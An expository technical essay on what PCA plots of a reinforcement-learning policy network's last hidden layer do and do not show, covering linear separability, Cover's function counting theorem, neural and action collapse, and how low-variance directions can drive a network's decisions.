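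The actions need not be linearly separable in an earlier layer or in the observation itself. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, cites a proof that two layers are enough to give one label to disconnected regions of the input. For example, let the input be one number x, with hidden units h₁ = max(0, x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, −x − 1). Action A has logit h₁ + h₂, and action B always has logit 1. Action A is then greedy when x is above 2 or below −2, so it has two separate regions with action B between them. No single threshold on x can separate the actions, but the line h₁ + h₂ = 1 separates them in the hidden layer.

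Nothing guarantees the result at earlier layers, so measuring it there is informative. Tětková and colleagues took pairs of inputs with the same predicted label, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations, and ran each point through the rest of the network. The score is the share of points that keep the label. The proof above shows that it must be 100% at the last layer. They found that regions were often approximately convex at earlier layers of networks for images, sound, text and human movement, and that further training on the labelled task generally made them more convex. The same measurement would work on a policy network, with an untrained copy for comparison.

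Finally, many robot-control policies output the action itself instead of scoring a list of actions. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) studied such networks for simulated walking and swimming, where the action is a piecewise linear function of the state. To colour a plot, a researcher has to divide the outputs into groups. Linear separability is again guaranteed if the colour shows whether one output w·h + b is positive or negative, because the border is then a hyperplane in the last hidden layer.

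### From the full layer to the plot

If the points are separable by action in the plot, they are also separable in the full layer. To see why, let V be the table whose columns are the plotted components, and let μ be the mean activation vector. A point's coordinates in the plot are

y = Vᵀ(h − μ)

Suppose a linear classifier with weights u_k and constants c_k sorts the plotted points. Substituting for y gives

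u_k·y + c_k = (V u_k)·h + c_k − (V u_k)·μ

The right-hand side is a linear score of h with weights V u_k, so the same classifier sorts the full layer.

Points that are separable in the full layer may not be separable in the plot. In the grid example, a classifier could sort the squares by action using the full layer, but not using the first component alone. The classifier for the full layer may need weights along a component that the plot leaves out. The plotted points are separable exactly when some classifier that sorts the full layer has weights only along the plotted components. The information theorist Thomas Cover used this link between restricted classifiers and projected points in his 1964 report *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*.

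A clean plot therefore shows, beyond the guaranteed separability, that the activations for different actions differ along directions of high variance. Nothing in the design of the readout ensures this. Neural collapse, a state in which activations with the same label shrink to one point, would produce it through training, but random weights would also produce it if the largest variation in the input happened to line up with the readout.

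A clean plot shows that some linear classifier could use the plotted directions, but the network's own readout may not use them.

The number of components needed to separate the greedy actions can be more informative than a two-dimensional plot. Adding a component never lowers the best possible accuracy on the recorded points, because a classifier can give it a weight of zero. With all the components, the best accuracy on greedy actions must be 100%, so a researcher can add components one at a time and report how many are needed to reach it. If two are enough, the main variation in the layer includes the differences between actions. If it takes 60, those differences are partly in directions of much lower variance, which most plots would not show.

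### Labels from outside the network

Tětková and colleagues distinguish model labels, which are the network's own predictions, from data labels, which come with the data. In reinforcement learning, the optimal action can serve as a data label. Unlike separability by greedy action, separability of the last hidden layer by optimal action is a test that a network can fail.

A state's true optimal action is easy to confuse with the action the network chooses. *Imitate Optimal Policy* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) groups states by their true optimal action, in experiments that include a small grid world where the agent can visit every state. However, the formula for its training objective defines the optimal action as the one "predicted by the model". These labels differ in some states unless the policy always chooses the best move, and grouping by the model's prediction would give separable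 groups whatever the network had learned.

The test also needs the readout's own accuracy as a baseline, because the readout is already a linear classifier for the optimal action. If an agent makes the optimal move in 80% of states, its readout scores 80% on the optimal labels without any new fitting. A new classifier that scores 81% on the same layer adds almost nothing. One that scores 95% on states it was not fitted to would mean that the layer has information about the optimal move that the readout does not use.

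The grid network is an example of that gap. Its original readout picks an optimal move on all five squares. With the replacement readout, in which "right" scores h₁ + h₂ and "up" always scores 5, an agent on the right-middle square steps off the board. The activations have not changed, so the layer is still separable by the moves the original readout picked. An agent can therefore act badly even when a different readout of the same layer would produce good moves.

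Passing this test still does not prove that a network has been trained. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* coloured its plots by reward, which is also a label from outside the network, and the plot for one untrained network looked about as orderly as the plot for a trained one.

### How many labels a layer can fit by chance

Another problem with labels from outside the network is that a layer with many units can separate the activations in a small recording under almost any labels, including random ones. Cover calculated how many units this takes for a recording of a given size.

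Take N points and give each one of two labels, which can be done in 2^N ways. Assume that the points are in general position, which for a layer of p units means that no p + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane. With d = p + 1, the number of labellings that a linear classifier can separate is

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

Cover's original count is for hyperplanes through the origin, where d is the number of units. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) notes that including a constant term in the classifier adds one dimension.

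Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof by adding one point at a time. Start with a separable labelling of N points and add a new point. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, a tiny shift can put the point on either side, so the old labelling leads to two new ones. If none does, the new point can have only one label. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that lead to two is C(N, d − 1). This gives

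C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

and repeating the step leads to the formula.

With two units, d is 3. A linear classifier can separate all 8 labellings of three points, so testing separability on three points is uninformative. It can separate 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. For the four corner points in the earlier example, the two it cannot separate are the crossed pattern and its mirror image. For six points, it can separate exactly half of the labellings, 32 of 64.

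With 512 units, d is 513. A linear classifier can separate every two-way labelling of 513 points in general position, and half of all labellings of 1,026. The separable fraction drops sharply around 1,026 points, from more than 99.99% at 900 to less than one in a million at 1,200. So if a researcher labels 500 states with an expert's choice between two moves and finds a perfect linear boundary in a 512-unit layer, this is no evidence that the layer encodes the expert's choice, because random labels would also be separable.

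Real activations are seldom in general position, which lowers these numbers. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) explains that if the points lie in a smaller subspace, the formula applies with the dimension of that subspace. For points in general position within a flat 40-dimensional slice of the layer, the half-way mark would be 82 points instead of 1,026. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the count to data on curved sets, where general position usually fails, and shows that the capacity depends on how many directions the pieces of the set span. Constant units, like those Remman and Lekkas found in their policy, do not add to the capacity.

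Recording more steps does not always solve the problem, because consecutive states are similar. If 50,000 activation vectors form 800 tight clumps and every point in a clump has the same label, the recording is about as easy to separate as 800 single points. A linear classifier on a 512-unit layer could then fit almost any labels for the clumps.

Testing on episodes set aside beforehand guards against this. Cover's report explains why a perfect fit is not enough. A new point is ambiguous if two hyperplanes both sort the training points correctly but put the new point on opposite sides. With random labels in a large layer, almost every new point is ambiguous until the number of training points N reaches 2d. After that, the ambiguous share is about 1/(N/d − 1). In a 512-unit layer, 2,052 training points would leave a third of new points ambiguous, and reducing the share to 1% would take nearly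 52,000.

Cover did not consider the case where points cluster by category, which is what a researcher testing whether the layer encodes the optimal action hopes to find. If the layer clusters states by optimal action, a classifier fitted on some episodes will also do well on others. If the labels are instead assigned at random between two equally common actions, the classifier will score about 50% on new episodes, however well it fits the old ones.

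Chance separation of this kind is a much smaller worry in the plot itself. With two plotted components, only half of random two-class labelings are linearly separable at six points, so random labels would almost never separate thousands of points cleanly. But greedy actions are not random labels, because the readout computes them from the activations. Measuring accuracy on new episodes doesn't improve the test, since the readout separates new activations as perfectly as old ones.

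## When the leading components line up with actions

A plot of the leading components separates the actions clearly when the directions of greatest variance in the last hidden layer also distinguish the actions. The readout does not guarantee this alignment. The alignment depends on how far apart the activations for different actions are and how widely the activations for the same action spread.

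### Variance within and between actions

Let μ be the mean of all recorded activation vectors, and μ_k the mean of those for which the network chose action k. The path from μ to any activation vector has two steps: from μ to the mean for its action, and from there to the vector itself. The covariance matrix splits in the same way:

S = S_B + S_W

S_B = Σ_k (n_k/n)(μ_k − μ)(μ_k − μ)ᵀ

Here n_k is the number of points with action k. S_B is the between-class covariance, which describes how the action means differ. S_W is the within-class covariance, the average spread of points around the mean for their own action. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) uses this split for image classifiers with the same number of examples per class.

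With K actions, S_B has rank at most K − 1. The differences μ_k − μ, weighted by n_k, add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others. In a layer of 512 units with four actions, the action means differ in at most three directions, and the remaining directions, at least 509 of them, contain only within-class variance.

Suppose the within-class variance is σ² in every direction, where each class is the set of activations for one of the K actions. The variance along a unit vector a is then σ² + aᵀS_B a, where S_B is the between-class covariance matrix. Because σ² is the same in every direction, the leading components are those with the most between-class variance, and the first K − 1 span all the differences between the action means.

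The leading components can separate actions even if the differences between actions are a small part of the total variance. For example, with two equally common actions, a 512-unit layer might have a within-action variance of 1 in every direction and a between-action variance of 10 along one of them. The first component would then have a variance of 11 out of a total of 522, or 2%. But the two action means would be 6.3 within-action standard deviations apart on it, so the plot would show two clean groups.

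Real activations rarely spread equally in all directions. On the five squares of the grid example, the mean activation for "right" differs from the overall mean by (−1/3, 1/3), and the mean for "up" differs from it by (1/2, −1/2). The two means differ only along the second component, (1, −1). The variance between actions is 8% of the total, and none of it is on the first component, where distance to the goal produces a large spread within each action.

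The leading components can still line up approximately with the actions when the spread is uneven. This requires the between-class variance in each of its K − 1 directions to be much larger than the within-class variance in any direction.

### PCA and linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is a method that uses the labels. PCA looks for the direction with the most total variance, aᵀS a, while LDA looks for the direction with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance:

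J(a) = aᵀS_B a / aᵀS_W a

LDA gives at most K − 1 useful directions, since S_B has no variance in the others. On the grid squares, J is 0 along the first principal component and 5 along the second, so LDA would pick the second component and discard the first. LDA has to invert S_W, which is impossible if a unit is constant, so researchers drop such units or add a small number to the diagonal of S_W.

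Clean separation of actions in a linear discriminant analysis (LDA) plot is weaker evidence than clean separation in a PCA plot. LDA uses the action labels to find directions that separate the actions, and in a large layer with few recorded points it will find some even if the labels are random. PCA does not use the labels, so it cannot fit them in this way. The two methods are most useful together, because if LDA separates the actions and PCA does not, the actions differ mainly in directions of low variance.

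### Neural collapse

Training can make the between-class variance dominate. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets, and kept training after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. They found four changes in the last hidden layer and the readout, which together they call neural collapse:

1. The activations for each class shrink towards their class mean, so S_W approaches zero.
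2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and form equal angles with each other.
3. The readout's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean.
4. The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the activation vector.

The arrangement of the means is a simplex, the most spread-out arrangement possible for K vectors with equal lengths and equal angles. Its angle follows from a short calculation. Let the K vectors have length 1 and let c be the cosine between any two of them. They add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero:

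K + K(K − 1)c = 0

which gives c = −1/(K − 1). Three means are 120° apart, like the spokes of a wheel. Four form a tetrahedron with angles of about 109°, and for 18 the angle is about 93°, little more than a right angle.

When two actions are equally common, their mean activations, measured from the overall mean, are always equal in length and opposite in direction, even in an untrained network, so only the shrinking of the within-action scatter S_W is evidence of training.

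In a fully collapsed layer, the readout's weights line up with the class means, so the leading components span the same directions as the readout. The network therefore uses the plotted directions in this case.

Several measures track how close a network is to collapse. The class-distance normalised variance (CDNV) compares two classes, a and b:

CDNV = (σ_a² + σ_b²) / (2‖μ_a − μ_b‖²)

where σ_a² is the total variance of class a around its mean. Averaged over all pairs of classes, it approaches zero as the classes shrink. For the simplex, researchers check whether the lengths of the means and the cosines between them stop varying. On the grid squares the CDNV is 4.9, which is nowhere near collapse, although a single line separates the two actions perfectly.

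Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, explain the simplex with a simplified network. Its last hidden layer's activations can take any value, subject to a limit on their average squared length, and the readout's weights have a similar limit. The training loss falls as the correct logit rises above the others. Because the lengths are limited, the loss is lowest when each class's activations point along that class's readout vector and the readout vectors are spread as widely as possible. Fang and colleagues proved that with balanced classes, every optimal solution of this model is a simplex.

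A network can still make good decisions without collapse. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) also cites later theoretical models in which arrangements with fewer dimensions than the simplex can be better, once the analysis accounts for training's tendency towards low-rank solutions.

The results also depend on which inputs are recorded. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) confirmed that activations usually collapse on training images, but found that they do not on new images from the same source. They also pointed out that a network trained for less than one pass through its data will not show this collapse, even if it performs well.

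A reinforcement-learning agent has no fixed training set, and many training methods discard each batch of play after a few passes. New episodes recorded for a plot are therefore more like Hui and colleagues' new images than the images they used for training. Collapse should be weaker in policy networks than in the classifiers known for it.

### What two components can show of a simplex

If a policy network with K equally common actions undergoes complete neural collapse, all the variance in its hidden activations is between action classes and is spread equally over K − 1 directions. Two components then explain 2/(K − 1) of the variance.

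| Actions | Cosine between action means | Explained by two components | Explained by three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | −0.33 | 67% | 100% |
| 6 | −0.20 | 40% | 60% |
| 9 | −0.13 | 25% | 38% |
| 18 | −0.06 | 12% | 18% |

An Atari joystick has 18 possible actions. If an agent uses all of them, a plot could explain only 12% of the variance even if the network groups its inputs perfectly by action. The typical distance between two action means in that plot is about a third of their distance in the layer, so a modest spread within each group would be enough to make the groups overlap.

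The equal eigenvalues also make the viewing angle arbitrary, because any two perpendicular directions among the K − 1 are an equally valid choice.

Two plots of the same network's activations can explain equal variance but arrange the actions differently. For example, the mean activations for up, down, left and right could be at (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), the corners of a tetrahedron. Plotting the first two coordinates gives a square with one action at each corner. Replacing the second coordinate with the difference between the second and third, divided by √2, puts up and down both at (1, 0), left at (−1, 1.41) and right at (−1, −1.41). Each plot explains exactly two thirds of the variance in the means.

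The square also distorts the distances between actions. Up looks closer to down and left than to right, but in the layer every pair of actions is the same distance apart. The plot is therefore not evidence that the network treats up and left as similar moves, because their apparent closeness comes from the projection.

In a real recording, small differences in within-class spread or in how often each action occurs determine the angle. Plotting several pairs of components helps, but a table of cosines between the action means is better because it is computed from the full layer and so does not depend on the view.

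Unequal action frequencies change the principal components in a predictable way. Suppose the mean activations for four actions still form a regular tetrahedron, but the agent chooses one action 70% of the time and the others 10% each. The between-class variance divides into shares of 58%, 21% and 21%. The first component separates the common action from the three rare ones, and the second is an arbitrary direction among the rare ones. Together they explain 79% of the between-class variance, compared with 67% when the frequencies are equal, although the means have not moved.

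With enough imbalance, the means do move. In Fang and colleagues' model, once common classes outnumber rare ones by more than a certain ratio, the readout vectors of all the rare classes merge into one, an effect they call minority collapse. In their tests on image classifiers with seven common and three rare classes, the merging began very close to the predicted ratio. If the same happens in a policy network, rare actions could overlap in a plot because the network barely distinguishes them. The cosines would show whether the overlap comes from this merging or from the viewing angle.

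### Groups produced by reward

Granato, Cartoni and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment on reward and grouping in *A Computational Model of Representation Learning in the Brain Cortex*. They trained a small network, built as a model of the brain, to sort 64 images of geometric figures in four colours, four shapes and four sizes. Each task had one rule, such as sorting by colour, which assigned one of four actions to every image. The network's upper perceptual layer learned partly by modelling the images and partly from reward, and they compared five mixtures of the two.

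Without reward, the images grouped by colour, if at all, whichever rule the task used. With moderate or strong reward learning, they grouped by the required action, and the groups became tighter as the influence of reward increased. When the rule was colour, the variance explained by two components rose from 62% to 99%. The required action is a label from outside the network, so grouping by it is better evidence of learning than grouping by the greedy action would be.

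However, Granato and colleagues applied PCA to the images that the network reconstructed from its hidden activations, not to the activations themselves, so the 99% partly reflects the pixels. In the usual RGB coding, four uniform patches of pure red, green, blue and yellow have 94% of their variance in two components, because yellow is a mixture of red and green. If the four colours were equally far apart, as in a regular simplex, the figure would be 67%.

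The networks with the tightest groups also did not perform best. When the upper layer had ten units and learned from reward alone, networks scored 0.90 on average, compared with 0.92 for the best mixture and 0.81 without reward. In one size-sorting example, the reward-only network formed three groups, but the task needed four.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the full simplex in policy networks, and named it action collapse. Their main test was a grid of two rows and four columns, with exits above and below the four central squares, which gives 12 states in all. They trained the network with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. They then set three conditions:

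1. The agent explores every state.
2. Each of the four moves is optimal in equally many states.
3. The agent visits all states equally often.

By the end of training, the average activations for each move, taken over the states where it was optimal, had come close to a simplex, as had the readout's weights. The activations for states with the same optimal move had almost merged. The result is credible, but it is narrow because a network with only 12 states can place each activation vector almost freely, which is what Fang and colleagues' model assumes.

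Zhou and colleagues also found action collapse in Car-Racing, a driving game, but not in the Atari games Breakout and Pong. For the Atari games, the evidence comes from the readout's weights, because they did not report average activations for ordinary agents. Nobody has a table of optimal moves for Car-Racing, so the labels there probably came from the trained network. Collapse would still be informative in that case, because the readout does not guarantee tight or evenly spaced groups of activations.

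The training objective explains why the three conditions matter. In simplified form, each state contributes

d(s) × log p(a* | s) × return

where d(s) is how often the agent visits the state and a* is its optimal action. Training pulls the state's activation vector towards the readout vector for a* and away from the others, and pulls the readout vectors in turn. A state the agent seldom visits has little effect, and one it never reaches has none. If an action is optimal mainly in such states, its readout vector stays short and close to those of other actions. The agent's own behaviour can make this worse, since an agent that favours one action early on may never reach the states where another is better.

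As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues fixed the readout as a simplex and trained only the layers before it. They proved that the best activation for each state then points along the readout vector of its optimal action, however unbalanced the states are, because the weight d(s) scales a state's term without changing which activation is best for it. The proof treats the activations as free variables and does not constrain states with d(s) = 0.

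With the fixed readout, the average activations in Breakout and Pong moved towards equal angles. The best scores improved in most games, but they still depended on exploration. When the agent in Pong made no extra random moves, its best score was 2.1 with the fixed readout and 3.1 with an ordinary one. With one random move in ten, the scores were 21.6 and 18.5. A tidy plot of such an agent would partly reflect the readout its designers chose, so it would not show that ordinary training leads to the same arrangement.

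Zhou and colleagues expect action collapse to be hard to find, or absent, in environments with more randomness and rarer rewards. Researchers mostly plot activations from agents in such environments.

### Groups produced by imitation

Collapse is easier to find when a network learns from an expert's recorded actions, because imitation with a fixed list of actions is ordinary classification. In *Control-Oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation*, Qi, Yin and Yang (2024) began with a car that must stop at a given point as quickly as possible. The best policy is known exactly. It applies full throttle or full brake until the car arrives, then neither. They trained a network on 5,000 examples of each of these three actions. After 1,000 passes through the data, the mean activation vectors for the three actions in the last hidden layer were equally long and 120° apart, an arrangement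 that two components can show completely.

One of the three groups, "nothing", was tight from the start, though, because its 5,000 examples were copies of a single state. "Nothing" is the correct action only when the car is at rest at the target.

Qi and colleagues next tested Lunar Lander, a game with four actions. They collected 500 demonstrations from a reinforcement-learning agent that received the lander's exact state, then trained a new network to imitate that agent from images. They measured the output of the new network's image encoder, several layers before the readout. During training, the CDNV and the variation in lengths and angles all fell close to zero. Activations at this layer need not be separable by action, so this is stronger evidence of learned organisation than the same result in the last hidden layer would be.

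Qi and colleagues also tested a task with continuous actions, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. A person gave 500 demonstrations, which yielded 55,480 training samples. The task had no list of actions to use as labels, so the researchers first sorted the demonstrated movements into five classes with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The encoder's features did not collapse by these classes, and the CDNV kept rising during training.

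They next labelled each sample by the block's position and rotation relative to the target, using eight classes based on whether the block had to move left or right, move up or down, and turn clockwise or anticlockwise. All three measures fell with these labels. The encoder appears to group images by how the block has to move and turn rather than by the robot's next movement.

Some of that result would appear even without real clusters. Suppose the encoder only copied the three relative coordinates, and these were evenly spread, so that the points filled the space without gaps. The eight class means would still be the corners of a cube, all equally far from its center, and the CDNV would be about 0.17. The cosines between the means would vary widely, however, with a standard deviation of 0.47, so the falling variation in angles is better evidence of clustering.

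Qi and colleagues also trained encoders to form these groups before the networks learned to act. With 100 demonstrations, this pretraining raised the share of the target the block covered from 42% to 72% for an O-shaped block and from 39% to 50% for a B-shaped one. They left reinforcement-learning policies for future work.

A simplex treats every pair of classes as equally different, which does not suit all actions. Steering far left, for example, is more like steering slightly left than steering far right. Son, Kim and Seo (2026), in *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation*, divided the direction to a robot's goal into five ordered classes and trained an image encoder to place the class means in order along a line computed from the class labels. If five means are evenly spaced on a line, one component captures all the between-class variance, whereas the first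 two components of a five-class simplex would capture only half.

On a simulated indoor route with intersections, the robot reached its goal in 91% of trials after this preparation, 12% after preparation with a simplex, and 17% with neither. The best arrangement evidently depends on how the actions relate to each other, so a plot that differs from a simplex is not a sign of poor training.

A form of collapse also occurs in networks that output continuous actions. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, trained networks to imitate experts in three simulated robot tasks: Swimmer and Reacher, whose actions consist of two numbers, and Hopper, whose actions consist of three. The last hidden layer had 256 units, but during training nearly all its variance became concentrated in the first two components for Swimmer and Reacher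 and the first three for Hopper. These components spanned the same directions as the readout's weights.

For such a network, a two- or three-dimensional PCA plot leaves out almost nothing. But the collapse occurred only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Even a very small penalty was enough. Researchers often train reinforcement-learning agents without weight decay, so a plot of a continuous-control agent may leave out much more.

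## How the plot can miss what the network uses

PCA ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. But how much a direction affects the agent's choice also depends on the readout's weights, which PCA does not use. The agent's actions can therefore depend entirely on a direction with almost no variance, while a direction with most of the variance has no effect on them.

### One policy, two opposite plots

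Suppose the last hidden layer has three ReLU units that vary independently. The first has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 25, and the readout weights on both are zero. The third takes the values 0 and 2 equally often, so its mean and variance are both 1. Action A's logit equals the third unit's activation, and action B's logit is always 1. The network therefore chooses A when the third unit is at 2 and B when it is at 0.

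Because the units are uncorrelated, the principal components are the units themselves, in order of variance. The first two components explain 125 of the total variance of 126, or 99.2%. This is far above the common 70% rule of thumb, yet the two colours are completely mixed in the plot.

Suppose we multiply the third unit's incoming weights and constant by 20. Because max(0, cx) = c × max(0, x) for any positive c, the unit now takes the values 0 and 40 and has a variance of 400. Dividing its readout weight by 20 keeps the network's output the same.

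| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the deciding unit | 0 or 2 | 0 or 40 |
| Its readout weight for action A | 1 | 1/20 |
| Logit of action A | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 |
| Variance explained by the deciding unit | 1/126 = 0.8% | 400/525 = 76% |
| Variance explained by the first two components | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Colours in the plot | mixed | two separate groups |

The two networks produce the same logits on every possible input, so no behavioural test could tell them apart. But one plot suggests that the layer does not distinguish the actions at all, and the other that distinguishing them is the main thing it does.

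The same change works for any ReLU layer. Let D be a diagonal table of positive factors, one for each unit. Then

W h + b = (W D⁻¹)(D h) + b

so the policy stays the same, while the covariance matrix changes from S to D S D.

Standardising the units makes the two plots identical, but it does not reveal the deciding unit. All three units then have a variance of 1, so PCA ranks no direction above another. In a larger layer, the deciding unit could still rank far below other components. For example, ten irrelevant units that rise and fall together would form a component with a variance of 10, compared with 1 for the deciding unit.

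Training does not choose these scales at random, however. Suppose it includes weight decay, the penalty on large weights. If v is the length of a unit's incoming weights and w the length of its readout weights, rescaling the unit by c changes its penalty to

c²v² + w²/c²

which is lowest when the incoming and readout weights are equally long. For the two irrelevant units w is zero, so the penalty keeps falling as their incoming weights shrink, and their variance would eventually disappear. This fits the finding by Andriopoulos and colleagues that variance became concentrated in the readout's directions only with weight decay. Without it, irrelevant variance can remain.

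### An easy feature and a hard one

Even when a network uses two pieces of information equally, one can take up far more variance than the other. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining inputs were noise. A linear readout computed a separate output for each feature from the same last hidden layer of 64 units. The networks learned both features perfectly, including on new data.

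To measure how strongly the layer represented a feature, they used linear regression to predict the activations from the feature's value and recorded the share of variance explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up about what the experiments mean for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. For a feature with two equally common values, this share is proportional to the squared distance between the mean activations for the two values. A tenfold difference in the share therefore means that the two means were about a third as far apart for the hard feature as for the easy one.

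On the first two components, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy feature. The hard feature had no visible effect there but appeared on the third component. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two, three or four easy features along with the hard one, the hard feature appeared on the fourth, fifth and sixth components, respectively. A t-SNE map showed the hard feature more clearly when there was only one easy feature, but with four, the map also became difficult to read.

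The same problem could arise with a game agent. Suppose its four actions combine moving left or right with firing or not firing, and that choosing a direction is easy but timing the shots is hard. If its last hidden layer resembled the ones in these experiments, the plot would show a "left" group and a "right" group, each with two colours thoroughly mixed, even if the agent had learned when to fire.

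A linear classifier could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer of even an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The feature most prominent in the leading components was therefore the least informative about what the network had learned.

Lampinen and colleagues traced the gap to two causes, one of which is learning order. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more variance. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still took up more variance.

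The other cause is that a network can represent a nonlinear feature in several ways, while a linear feature has only one natural representation, apart from linear transformations. For example, a simpler relative of the hard feature is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute it as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods have different intermediate steps, so they produce different patterns of activation, and a network that mixes them spreads the feature's variance over more directions.

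To account for this, the researchers predicted the activations from every possible pattern of the four relevant inputs, instead of only from whether their sum was odd. This closed the gap only when combined with training on the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature then came out slightly ahead. The explanation is convincing for these networks, but the correction requires knowing in advance which inputs matter, and nobody knows this for an agent that plays from screen images.

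Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. This is partly because a feature contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance, where p is the share of examples that contain it and d is the distance between the mean activations with and without it. For the same d, a feature present in 10% of examples contributes 0.09d² and one present in half contributes 0.25d². An action that the agent seldom takes has the same disadvantage in a PCA plot, however clearly the network distinguishes it.

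The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. It usually persisted with weight decay, but in small networks with dropout, which switches off random units during training, some training algorithms produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. In one task, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour in ResNets, image networks with shortcuts between layers, although colour was easier to learn. A researcher therefore cannot correct a plot by assuming a fixed bias.

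The network used the low-variance direction. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted one network's activations along the hard feature's direction, the network's answers about that feature reversed. Its answers about the easy feature changed only when the shift was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller shift than reversing those about the easy one, as expected if the hard feature's groups are closer together.

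Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data that stay encrypted. Decrypting the result of any step gives what the same step would have produced on the original data. A system can thus use information at every step although no simple analysis of its internal state would find it. They note that such computation is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that this may hint at why real networks tend towards simpler formats. In a policy network, the greedy action cannot be hidden this way in the last hidden layer, because a linear readout must compute it from that layer. Other information in that layer could be hidden, and so could the action in earlier layers.

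### Variance and importance in other networks

*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) gives an example from an agent whose task involves stopping at a particular location. Its network is recurrent, meaning that it feeds its activations back into itself. The sixth component explained only 4.1% of the variance, but clamping it (setting its value from outside) reduced performance on uncued trials by 93%. The activity stayed within its normal range, so the drop did not result simply from pushing the network into a state it never enters. The leading components also influenced where the agent stopped, so a plot of them would have been relevant but seriously incomplete.

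Large language models can show an even stronger mismatch. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, two of 768 dimensions hold 90% of the variance after the third block of layers. Keeping only high-variance directions ruined the model's predictions. In a Mistral model, the researchers compared the 128 leading components with the 128 directions that best matched activity near the end of the network. The two sets overlapped by 4%, close to what random directions would give in a layer of about 4,000 dimensions.

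*Variance Is Not Importance* proposes measuring a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by its sensitivity, which is how strongly the output responds to a change along that direction. For the three-unit network, the squared readout weight can serve as the sensitivity. The deciding unit then has an importance of 1 × 1 = 1 in the original network and 400 × 1/400 = 1 in the rescaled one, and the other two units have zero importance in both. Unlike variance, this product does not depend on the arbitrary scale of the units.

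The paper's reasoning about GPT-2 is less sound. It reports that sensitivity is roughly equal in all dimensions and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity is equal and variance is concentrated in a few dimensions, the product of the two is as concentrated as the variance. The damaged predictions are better evidence that low-variance directions matter.

Some methods still measure importance by variance. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which searches for shortcuts that a network relies on, defines a concept's importance as its share of the variance explained in a layer. If the units were not standardised, the concept behind the deciding unit would have an importance of 0.8% in one version of the three-unit network and 76% in the other.

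### Features of the activations and features of the model

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers who apply PCA to hidden activations hope that structure in the activations corresponds to structure in the network's computation. They add that PCA is no longer a leading method for decomposing language models. One reason is that a network may represent more features than it has units if each feature is rarely active, but PCA cannot find more directions than there are units.

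Chughtai and Bushnaq, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, challenged this hope in a 2025 blog post, *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They argue that methods which decompose one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations, which describe how the points are distributed, rather than features of the model, the quantities its later computations use. These methods include PCA and sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rebuild each activation from a few directions chosen from a long list.

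Their first example is a network that computes a function of two numbers, x and y. In the data, every pair (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. Its activations will still show the curve, or a distorted version of it, because they are a transformation of the inputs. An analyst might mistake the curve for something the network had learned. In Mountain Car, for instance, the laws of motion tie position to velocity along each run, so a plot could show smooth loops even if the policy didn't use that relationship.

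Another example is a network that approximates x² with ten ReLU units. Each unit computes max(0, aᵢx + bᵢ), and the output is a weighted sum of the ten, so the only direction in the ten-dimensional layer that affects the output is the direction of the output weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq expect that PCA would probably not return this direction.

A commenter who tried the example found two dominant components and worked out why they appear when the constants bᵢ are zero. For positive x, the activations are x times one fixed vector, and for negative x they are |x| times another, so all the points lie on two straight lines. A plot of two components therefore captures all the variance. But its axes describe how the units respond to x, and the plot doesn't show which combination of units the network uses.

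Chughtai and Bushnaq give a third example in which a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers might use colour and shape separately, or they might use the four combinations. The activations can be identical in both cases, so they cannot show on their own which of the two the later layers use.

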